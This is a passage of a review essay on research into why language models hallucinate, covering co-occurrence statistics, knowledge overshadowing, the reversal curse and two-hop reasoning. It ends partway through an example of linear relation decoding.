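Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, searched the training text for words that appear together. In their hypothetical example, Canada appears 246 times with Toronto and 19 times with Ottawa, so a model that relies on co-occurrence would complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto".

One study tested four open models on facts from 41 relations and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. The models did worse on facts whose subject and object rarely appeared in the same document. Larger models and finetuned models were more accurate overall, but they still did worse on these facts.

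Some errors look just like the Toronto example. GPT-J, the largest of the four models with 6 billion parameters, gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London (246 shared documents) instead of Detroit (19). It named Google (5,167) instead of Nokia (1,744) as the owner of Bell Labs. But the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right one did in only 38% of GPT-J's errors. In the other 62%, the right answer shared at least as many, so a simple preference for the answer that appears most often with the subject cannot explain those errors.

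The share was much higher for rare facts, at 85% when the right answer appeared in only about 2% of the documents that mentioned the subject. Much of that rise is to be expected, because almost any wrong answer appears with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. A more informative result is that even for the rarest facts, GPT-J's wrong answers appeared on average in about a quarter of the documents that mentioned the subject.

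Kang and Choi also tried a rule that always picks the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were all of the right kind, such as cities, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The candidate that co-occurs most with the subject is therefore usually correct, which makes the correlation hard to interpret. Documents that mention both Canada and Ottawa often describe how the two are related, so a model that learns relations but needs many examples would also do worse on rare pairs.

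### Familiar conclusions that do not follow

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, built questions in which familiarity misleads. They asked models whether one sentence follows from another. "George Bush is a politician from Texas", for example, follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas". They suspected two biases:

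- **Attestation bias** is a tendency to say that a conclusion follows because the training text contains it.
- **Relative frequency bias** is a tendency to say that a conclusion follows when its wording is more common than that of the first sentence. This often works, because general words are more common than specific ones, and anyone who sprints also runs.

To isolate the first bias, they replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, which produced sentences such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion was as familiar as before but usually no longer followed, so a model that said yes was usually wrong. In a manual check, 9.6% of the conclusions still followed by accident. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to say wrongly that a conclusion followed when they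 also said it was true.

For the second bias, the researchers also replaced names with placeholders such as "location X", so that the models could not recognise the statements. The models were then 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly say yes when the first sentence had the rarer wording. The first bias reduced performance especially sharply. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on unaltered questions where its memory pointed to the right answer and 11 where it pointed to the wrong one.

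Only the relative frequency bias depends purely on word statistics. To show attestation bias, a model has to recognise a whole statement, which takes more than associating Bush with Texas. The model has learned something close to a fact and uses it to answer a question about something else. Both biases also cause errors about a supplied text, and the hypothesis applies less directly to such errors.

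### The law of knowledge overshadowing

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Yuji Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that models combine true statements into false ones even when their training text contains nothing false. When a question sets several conditions, one may "overshadow" another. For example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea chose Kim Jong Un.

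The group then proposed a formula for how often this happens, in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). One of their finetuning sets asks where various events took place. For every five events in Dubai, there is one in Istanbul. The relative hallucination rate *R* compares how often the model says "Dubai" in the two cases:

*R* = *p*(Dubai | an Istanbul event) / *p*(Dubai | a Dubai event)

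Suppose that the model says "Dubai" for 40% of the Istanbul events and all of the Dubai events. Then *R* is 0.4. The proposed law is

*R* = *α* log(*P* / *P*c)

where *P* is the ratio of common to rare examples, here 5, and *α* and *P*c are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to *R*. A law of the same form holds for the length of the question relative to the words that the model overlooks. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", that ratio is 7, because only one of the seven words is "singer". A third law of this form holds for model size, so larger models did worse at a given imbalance.

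The researchers fitted the law to models they had trained on meaningless strings of tokens, then used it to predict *R* for models finetuned on sentences about invented facts. The predictions were off by 8% on average. This is a good result, but they tested only ratios between 2 and 100. The formula must fail at some higher ratio, because the logarithm in it grows without limit and would eventually give an error rate above 100%.

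There is less evidence for ordinary training text. The researchers say they cannot accurately count pieces of knowledge in a huge, noisy collection. They report five prompts to Olmo-7B, an open model whose training text is public. In one, they asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and the model named Albert Einstein.

Their remedy, called CoDA, is also a test of the causal claim. Suppose a user asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model is about to name Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. CoDA runs the question again with "African" hidden and scores each possible next token *y* by

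log *p*(*y* | full question) − log *p*(*y* | question with "African" hidden)

Bengio is likely with or without the word "African", so his score drops, while names that depend on the word gain. CoDA raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 41% to 65% on questions about when invented events happened. It does not change the weights, so the model must already have had the information needed for the extra correct answers. But CoDA did about as well as normal generation on standard knowledge tests such as TriviaQA. Either few of the errors on such tests come from overshadowing, or CoDA does not correct those that do.

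### Tracing an error to its trigger

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, start from a hallucination and look for the words in the prompt that triggered it. The words may be scattered, as long as they stay in order, and together they form a subsequence. The strength of the association between a trigger *s* and an output *o* is

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ *P*(*o* in the output | *s* in the prompt) / *P*(*o* in the output) ]

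Suppose a model names Elton John in 1 of every 1,000 answers overall, but in 1 of every 10 when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*. Then Ψ is log 100, about 4.6. In the researchers' own example, the prompt describes a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo is a correct answer. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes Olmo-7B more likely to answer with Elton John, who composed songs for the film. In a simplified version of their theory, a hallucination occurs when the false answer's strongest association exceeds the true answer's.

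To test the triggers they found, Sun and colleagues kept half of each prompt and replaced the rest with other text, some of it random. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same hallucination 47% of the time, and Olmo-7B did so 43% of the time. With triggers found by the best rival methods, the rates were 20% and 28%. Fragments of a web address were enough to make GPT-4o describe a famous paper on training neural networks, although the address did not lead to that paper.

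They also searched Olmo's training text for documents containing each trigger and counted how many also contained the false answer. The larger that share, the more reliably the trigger tended to reproduce the error (a correlation of 0.72). This is some of the best evidence that associations in ordinary training text lead to particular false answers. Sun and colleagues say that hallucinations arise when "more frequent but non-factual associations" prevail, but the comparison covers only the false answers, so it does not show that the true answers had weaker associations in the same text.

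The theory also does not distinguish between the two kinds of learner in the toy corpus. "Marie Curie was born in" is also a subsequence, and it is strongly associated with Warsaw. So right answers come from associations as well, and a long enough trigger can specify a relation.

### Two paths to an answer

If a user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive, many models recommend walking. The car then stays dirty. This is the motivating example in Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which explains such errors as a competition between paths to an answer. In their mathematical model, a language model first picks out a cue in the prompt, called a key, and then retrieves a task that goes with it. The key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance. The key "car wash" leads to the task of getting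 a car cleaned. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *z* adds up all the paths:

*P*(*y* | *z*) = Σ *P*(*k*, *t* | *z*) × *P*(*y* | *z*; *k*, *t*)

Here *k* is a key and *t* is a task. The first factor is the weight of the path, and the second is how likely that path is to produce *y*. The main theorem compares a shortcut path, marked *s*, with the correct path, marked with a star:

*P*(*y*s | *z*) / *P*(*y*\* | *z*) ≳ [π(*k*s, *t*s) / π(*k*\*, *t*\*)] × [*P*(*y*s | *z*; *k*s, *t*s) / *P*(*y*\* | *z*; *k*\*, *t*\*)] ≳ 1

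The symbol π stands for how often a key and task occur together in the training text, and ≳ means "at least about". The odds in favour of the shortcut answer are at least about the ratio of the two paths' frequencies times the ratio of their confidence in their answers. If short distances occur with walking nine times as often as car washes occur with bringing a car, and the two paths have equal confidence, the odds in favour of walking are at least about nine to one.

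### How much the theorem assumes

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates after reading a prompt are the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the prompt fits one candidate than the other. Hu and colleagues set this second factor to 1 by assuming that, once a prompt has brought up two candidate keys, the rest of it does not shift the balance between them. They make the same assumption about tasks. They also define the shortcut as the more frequent path and assume that it is at least as confident as the correct one. The right-hand side is therefore a number above 1 multiplied by a number that is at least 1.

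The assumptions therefore contain almost the whole conclusion. A model that gives no weight to the evidence in a prompt will follow frequency. But the disputed question is whether models ignore that evidence, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that they do.

The proof also drops a factor that can change the odds. Suppose that the two keys are equally common, and that the shortcut key goes with its task half of the time and the correct key with its task 5% of the time. The theorem gives odds of ten to one for the shortcut. But Hu and colleagues have already ruled out all tasks except these two. If neither key ever goes with the other's task, each key always leads to its own task, and the odds are even.

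Hu and colleagues say that their assumption applies to candidates that rarely appeared together in training. If a model has often seen two candidates together, it may have learned which one matters in which context. Researchers could test this by checking whether models make more errors on pairs that rarely appear together in the training text. Hu and colleagues did not do this because they had no access to the training text of the models they studied.

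An appendix gives a more informative version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each path by a factor of up to *B*. The shortcut is then guaranteed to keep the greater weight only if it was more than *B*² times as frequent in training, or more than nine times for *B* = 3. But some evidence should outweigh any frequency. If a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, the physicist is not Einstein, however often Einstein and special relativity appear together. Experiments are needed to measure how much weight real models give such evidence.

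### Choosing between similar scientists

Hu and colleagues built a test set called TrapQA, and its larger part has 2,925 questions about scientists. They took 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, found the pairs with the most similar profiles, and had Gemini write a description meant to fit both members of each pair. Each question adds a fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten without web search, and the correct answer is Witten.

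In separate conversations, the researchers probed for the deciding fact by asking whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. The table gives percentages for models that newer versions have since replaced.

| Model | Thinking | Wrong scientist | Both probes right | Wrong scientist when both probes right | Share of errors with both probes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9 | 76.3 | 19.0 | 60.7 |
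| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2 | 59.5 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6 | 79.3 | 6.0 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5 | 97.1 | 2.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.1 | 97.7 | 2.6 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8 | 85.5 | 7.9 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 53.0 |

Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because it helped write the questions. But every model sometimes chose a scientist it could rule out. In between 36% and 80% of the errors, the model had answered both probes correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could compare two people well when given the facts.

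The probes are yes-or-no questions, so some right answers will be lucky guesses. Claude with low thinking got exactly one probe right on 667 questions, so many of the 2,233 questions where it got both right could be due to luck. Gemini with low thinking got exactly one right on only 84 questions and both right on 2,841, so lucky guesses on the probes are a poor explanation for the 57 errors it made on those 2,841.

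Hu and colleagues also report that models got both probes wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors, which they take as a sign that complete ignorance is rare. That inference is weaker because the right answer is always yes to one probe and no to the other, so a model that knows neither fact and always says no will get exactly one right.

Thinking cut Claude's errors from 699 to 182 and DeepSeek's from 1,089 to 309. Because thinking adds nothing to a model's weights, this is a further reason to believe that the models had already learned the facts. Many of the errors were therefore failures to use a relation that the model had learned, whereas the causal claim is that the model failed to learn it. Other researchers have measured more directly how many facts models store but fail to recall.

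### Fame and wrong answers

The probes do not show that a stronger association caused the errors. Each question has only two options, so every error looks as if the model took the "shortcut", whichever scientist is more familiar. To check whether models prefer famous names, Hu and colleagues scored each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their Wikipedia page.

Instead, all eight set-ups made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with high thinking was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the rest. One likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. When a model missed one of the two probes, it was more likely to choose the wrong scientist if that probe tested the fact that ruled the scientist out.

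Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be more specific than fame, such as an association between a scientist and a particular award or university. That is possible, but they did not measure those associations. Their results are stronger evidence that models fail to use what they know than that frequency in the training text causes this failure.

### When the prompt contains the facts

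The other part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. The researchers took strong word associations from a database of people's responses and built scenarios in which the obvious choice does not work. In one, a user has to tell a lighting operator who is running a live performance about a spare cable. The right choice is to send a message by headset, but a model chose to tap the operator on the shoulder. Claude got 16.2% of these questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Gemini 3.6% and DeepSeek, with thinking off, 36.4%.

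The prompt and common sense supply everything needed to answer correctly, so missing facts about the world don't explain most of these errors. However, the set has no matching questions without a tempting option, so we cannot tell how many of the errors the tempting options caused.

Stating the relations in the prompt does not always prevent false answers either. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues studied models that receive a graph or table written out as text. The models still hallucinated when the text contained enough information to answer. Their attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt influence the next word, was concentrated on shortcut-like features.

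A shortcut may even form from relations that a model has learned. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) treats reasoning as following links in a graph and describes two sources of error. Early in training, memorised knowledge overrides the conditions in a prompt. Later, routes of several steps that the model frequently follows collapse into direct links. The model can then skip from the start of such a route to its end, even when a prompt has changed a step in between.

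## Can models reverse and combine facts?

A person who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can name both Cruise's mother and Pfeiffer's son. If they also know where Pfeiffer was born, they can say where Cruise's mother was born. A program can answer both kinds of question from a knowledge graph by following a link backwards, or by following one link and then another. Both are therefore good tests of whether a model has learned a relation or something more limited. To judge whether failing to learn relations causes hallucination, we also need to know whether a model that fails these tests gives a wrong name, which is a hallucination, or says "I don't know."

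### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious people. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another 30 always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact came in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third set of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

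| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The researchers also found that, when given a description, models of four sizes assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. More facts and more wordings did not help, and a Llama model failed in the same way.

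This counts against the idea that the models had learned relations, but it also fits poorly with the learning claim. Co-occurrence has no direction, so a model that had learned co-occurrence statistics would have given Barrington a higher probability after the film's title. The finetuned models had learned only which words come after which.

Berglund and colleagues then tested real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the child from the parent, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. This is probably partly because few texts about Tom Cruise's family, for example, start with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The prompt included an example of answering "I don't know", and the researchers counted only correct answers, so GPT-4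 may have declined to answer in some of the failed cases instead of giving a false name.

### The direction of training

The usual explanation is that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" rewards a model for predicting the film from the name, but not the name from the film. Berglund and colleagues call the resulting change to the weights "myopic". They also cite Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's output. Examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than examples in the reverse order, including for facts from pretraining.

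If the explanation is right, models that do not learn strictly from left to right should do better. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on one reversal test, where Llama scored 0%. Models also did far better on reversed questions when they were trained on every passage both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Golovneva and colleagues add that larger training collections will not solve the problem by themselves, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

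*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) narrows down which part of the training lets models reverse facts. The researchers hid words in each fact and trained models to restore them, so a model sometimes had to restore the name from the description. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, then answered 45% of reversed questions about invented celebrities correctly. BERT, an older and smaller model that reads in both directions at once, answered 86% correctly. When the researchers never hid the name, both scores fell to zero.

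They then tested whether the repaired models stored a fact and its reverse as one entry or two. A model's internal state just before it completed "A > B" was far from its state just before it completed the reverse. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not tell from the change in state between two facts whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. This suggests two separate entries, though the classifier would miss a more complicated link between them.

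A correct answer to a reversed question is weaker evidence of a learned relation than it seems, because the model may have memorised the fact separately in each direction. These two versions can also contradict each other. If somebody corrects only one, the model will state the new fact in one direction and the old fact in the other.

### A repair that adds no reversed facts

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found that a model can learn to reverse some facts without seeing them reversed. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to training text containing facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters went from answering almost no reversed questions correctly to answering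 about 50% correctly.

They also analysed a transformer with a single layer. It scores each possible answer by adding a contribution from the subject and one from the relation. If it trains only on husbands, then for the question "Who is Bob's wife?" it ends up with

score(Alice) − score(any other wife) = 0

The model has learned what kind of answer to give, but has no preference among the wives. If there are 100 wives and it has to choose one, it will be wrong 99 times in 100. So in this simplified setting, the missing reverse fact leads to a false statement unless the model can decline to answer. Once the identity sentences are in the training text, the difference becomes positive and the model chooses Alice. Training tends towards the most compact weights that fit the data, and the most compact weights that fit both kinds of sentence also contain the reverse facts.

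The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which Ma and colleagues defend as a simplified picture of what pretraining teaches. The model therefore starts with the inverse relation and only has to learn that this inverse applies to Alice and Bob.

### Reversal as a binding problem

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained transformers from scratch on data that represented each person and each relation with its own single symbol. The data stated each fact in both directions for some pairs of people and in only one direction for others. When tested on the missing directions, the models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second.

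When the researchers replaced each person's symbol with a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and let people share parts of names, accuracy fell to 0.0%. So a transformer trained to predict the next item can learn to reverse facts, and the difficulty comes from recognising people by their names and spelling those names out.

Wang and Sun link this to the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science about how a brain or network joins scattered pieces of information into one concept. They suggest two causes. One is that a model represents a person one way in its lower layers, when it processes the name as input, and another way in its upper layers, when it is about to output the name. Training on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" links the input representation of Tom to the output representation of Mary. The reverse question needs a link from the input representation of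 Mary to the output representation of Tom, but the training doesn't teach the model that the two representations of each name refer to the same person.

The other cause is interference between people with similar names. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors for two people, and let *α* and *β* be the activity of the neurons that produce them. A training step of size *η* that reduces the error *L* changes *a* by

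Δ*a* = −*η* ‖*α*‖² ∂*L*/∂*a* − *η* (*α*·*β*) ∂*L*/∂*b*

The first term is the correction meant for *a*. The second is a correction meant for *b* that also changes *a*, in proportion to the overlap *α*·*β*, so it is zero when there is no overlap. Suppose that ‖*α*‖² is 1 and the overlap between Tom Smith and Tom Jones is 0.3. Whatever the model learns about Jones then also changes its representation of Smith, at 30% of the strength of a correction meant for Smith.

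To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the vector for a person instead of the person's name. It learned to reverse many facts, but it did worse with more layers and with more shared names, as the interference account predicts. Giving each name its own slot in a memory layer improved the results considerably. The memory layer did not help a standard transformer, so the mismatch between reading and writing seems to be the main obstacle.

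The repaired design relied on the researchers knowing in advance where in the network each concept would be, so it can't yet be used to train a chatbot. But the diagnosis is more specific than the claim that models fail to learn relations. Marcus used "binding" for the tie between a thing and its properties. Here the model has stored the relation in one direction but fails to link a person in one role to the same person in another.

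### Facts in the prompt

Models can easily reverse a fact that is given in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put their invented sentences in the prompt and asked GPT-3 to reverse them. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, was right at least 96% of the time. The failure to reverse facts learned in training therefore comes from how training stores them, not from a general inability to see that "A is B" implies "B is A". Some models that cannot produce the answer to a reversed question can still recognise it in a list, which also suggests that recall is part of the problem.

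Combining facts in a prompt is somewhat harder. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that models tended to guess at random between conclusions when the prompt also contained irrelevant premises. Newer models do better. In a test described below, Claude Opus 4.5 followed chains of two or three links through lookup tables without an error, as long as the prompt repeated the tables and the question.

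### Two facts learned apart

Researchers call the unnamed entity that links the facts in a two-step question the bridge. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) calls the failure to answer such questions the two-hop curse. The researchers finetuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always in separate documents. The two-step question for this pair was where Russ's spouse was born, and the bridge was Hay. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on 243 other pairs.

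The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write out the intermediate step, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to answer immediately, all four models scored no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities could be checked gave the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another question. All the answers in training were names of cities, so the models presumably named wrong cities instead of declining to answer, which would make these failures hallucinations.

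Models may fail to combine two facts because the facts are stored in the wrong order. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so it cannot use a fact stored in layer 10 if it only finds the entity linking the two facts in layer 20. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues forced the first fact of each pair into lower layers and the second into higher ones, but accuracy did not improve.

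Putting both facts in the same training document did help. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model can then learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, because the two words appear together, and answer correctly without combining the facts. Many correct answers about real people may also come from such direct links, so *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues take that study to show that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of earlier models' success.

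Their own last experiment rules out such links. They taught Llama 3 8B facts connecting invented people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. No text connects her with Martin Odersky, who created Scala. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had always combined the facts it recalled. It scored roughly 20%. So models can combine separately learned facts without thinking, but this one did so only about a third as often as it could have.

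### A word to write or an entity to use

Balesni and colleagues offered a tentative explanation similar to Wang and Sun's. In training, the model learns to write "Hay" after "Russ is married to". To answer the two-step question, it has to use Hay to look up another fact, and a representation suited to writing a word may not be suited to looking something up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies of model internals that are consistent with this explanation. In those studies, a model often finds the bridge correctly, but its later layers do not use it.

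In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) tested the idea by changing facts that models already knew. For example, a model might learn that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan and then have to name her country's head of state. The table shows the percentage of 213 such questions that models answered correctly without thinking.

| Model | Original facts | Changed fact, plain finetuning | Changed fact, Shi's method |
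|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 30 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52 | 30 | 63 |

After plain finetuning, the models produced the changed fact at least 97% of the time. But when they processed "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", their internal state was about as far from their usual state for Japan as before finetuning. Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has after processing "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this change alone raised a finetuned Qwen2.5's accuracy from below 30% to about 54%, so the model could often do the second lookup once it had the right starting point.

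Shi's method builds this into finetuning by adding a penalty:

‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the model's state at the end of the phrase about Hart's country, and *e* is the original model's state for Japan at the same layer. The penalty is zero when the two match. The method uses no two-step questions in training, so its success is good evidence that the models could already combine facts. Dai and colleagues' remedy, which pulls a middle layer towards a later one, did worse than plain finetuning in Shi's test. This may be because Dai and colleagues had added new facts, while Shi was replacing old ones.

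Shi also found that the models gave the bridge itself, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state, in 25% to 56% of their errors after finetuning, whether on plain text or on text with added reasoning exercises. The causal claim predicts this kind of error, but the models had also just trained intensively on that one answer, which makes them likely to repeat it. In other errors, the models named the leader of the person's old country, so they had followed the relations correctly but started from an outdated fact.

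### Newer models without thinking

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and all are now old. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tested larger models on facts they had learned in pretraining and required them to answer immediately. A typical question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The questions join facts that rarely appear together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

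| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance with four steps. The figures for Opus and Gemini come from prompts that listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers carry no information, but they give the model more computation before it answers. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Google does not allow users to turn its thinking off. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer with visible thinking as wrong, but some answers may still have relied on hidden thinking.

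Gemini scored 89% when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. So recalling two facts at once is easier than using one to find the other, which fits the idea that models have the most trouble with the link between the facts.

Leading models of late 2025 therefore still failed many two-step questions when they answered without thinking, but far fewer than GPT-4 had. With thinking, the model writes the bridge down and then reads it like any other word, so the mismatch no longer matters. It is less clear that thinking cures the reversal curse, because a model that cannot get from Pfeiffer to Cruise has nothing to write down first. It would have to think of Cruise in some other way and then check who his mother is. The 2026 experiments on reversal used models with at most 4 billion parameters, so they show that the curse persists in ordinary training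 but not how often it affects a current chatbot.

### The same story in pieces

*EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) made the clearest early link between failing to connect facts and inventing them. It tested whether a model can bring together several facts learned from separate passages, and it measured false statements directly.

The researchers generated 1,800 short stories from templates, 100 for each of 18 tasks. The tasks cover counting, listing, ranking, timing, cause and effect, uniqueness and consistency. For example, three sentences in a story might describe Tom going fishing on Monday, hiking on Wednesday and fishing on Saturday. The question is how many times he went fishing. In other tasks, the model has to work out whether one event came before another, or how much money someone would have if they had not sold a pencil.

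The researchers tested Google's T5, a version of it trained to follow instructions called Flan-T5, and Meta's OPT. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters. They finetuned two copies of each model, one on the whole stories and the other on the same stories cut into 6,800 single sentences, each with a title such as "Tom's Vacation, Part 2/3". Both copies also trained on 1,800 solved questions about other stories, to learn the form of the answer. A model had to recite the full story, do any necessary reasoning and then give its conclusion. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every word matched.

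Every model did much better after training on whole stories than after training on separate sentences. Prato and colleagues then split the answers into recitation, reasoning and conclusion. The models trained on separate sentences made errors mainly in reciting the story. When they recited it correctly, their reasoning and conclusions were about as good as those of their counterparts trained on whole stories.

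To measure these errors, they defined a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = recited sentences that contain an error / all recited sentences

In one story, Hailey worked from home on Wednesday only. The model repeated that sentence but added that she also worked from home on Friday, so its rate of false statements for this answer is 1/2. On the training data, the rate was at most 0.2% for all models, which means they had memorised the sentences almost perfectly. On test questions, the rate was clearly higher for the models trained on separate sentences.

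When the models failed, they made false statements. The stories they recited were about the right length whichever way they had trained, so they filled gaps with sentences of the right kind instead of leaving them empty. One model had Braili making a phone call at noon, an event that is absent from her story but common in others made from the same template. This resembles Marcus's explanation of the error about Harry Shearer, in which a word that suits the category fills the blank. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, because each template offered only a few possible events, so almost any mistake would have looked typical.

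Unlike most evidence for the causal claim, this result comes from an experiment that changed how the facts were connected in training but kept their content the same. Prato and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective. A model learns whatever helps it predict the next word within a passage, and the second part of Tom's vacation does not help it predict the third when the two never appear together. The models failed even though the titles stated which sentences belonged together and in what order.

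But the two conditions differed in other ways. The models trained on whole stories had been trained to write each story from beginning to end, as the test required. All models trained for the same number of steps, which allowed about 5,000 passes through the whole stories and their solved questions but only about 2,100 through the separate sentences and theirs. The near-perfect recall of the training data suggests that this difference in passes mattered little. Every solved example also recited a complete story, so the models had no examples of answers saying that part of a story could not be remembered.

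Reciting the story first is a simple form of thinking, but it did not prevent the errors. Thinking helped with two-step questions because the first fact supplied the name needed to find the second. In this task, one title led to several sentences, and the model had to find all of them and stop after the last one.

Larger models hallucinated less in both conditions. Prato and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to do as well with separate sentences as an 80-million-parameter model did with whole stories. The estimate comes from small models finetuned on template stories, so it is a poor guide to a current model trained on thousands of articles about the same event, many of which tell the whole story.

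## Which relations do models learn?

A model that cannot reverse or combine facts may still have learned relations in a narrower sense. For example, it might have one general method for finding any country's capital but no method for finding the country from its capital. Researchers have looked for such methods inside trained models and tested whether models can learn relations that no training document states. Both kinds of experiment count against the claim that models fail to learn relations.

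### One map for a whole relation

A model that learns only co-occurrence stores a separate association strength for each pair of words, such as France and Paris or Japan and Tokyo. A model that has learned the relation "capital of" could instead use one procedure for every country. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for such procedures, mainly in GPT-J.

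By the middle layers, a model has built a vector *s* that contains information about the subject of a sentence. In the last layer, just before it answers, it has another vector *o*, from which it picks the next token. A great deal of complicated arithmetic comes between the two. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one simple formula could stand in for all of it:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *W* is a matrix (a grid of numbers) that stretches and turns the subject's vector, and *b* is a vector that shifts the result. Mathematicians call this an affine map. Each relation has its own *W* and *b*, which stay the same for every subject.

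Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but suppose that they contain two, and that the map for capitals is

*o*₁ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + 1
*o*₂ = 2*s*₂ − 1

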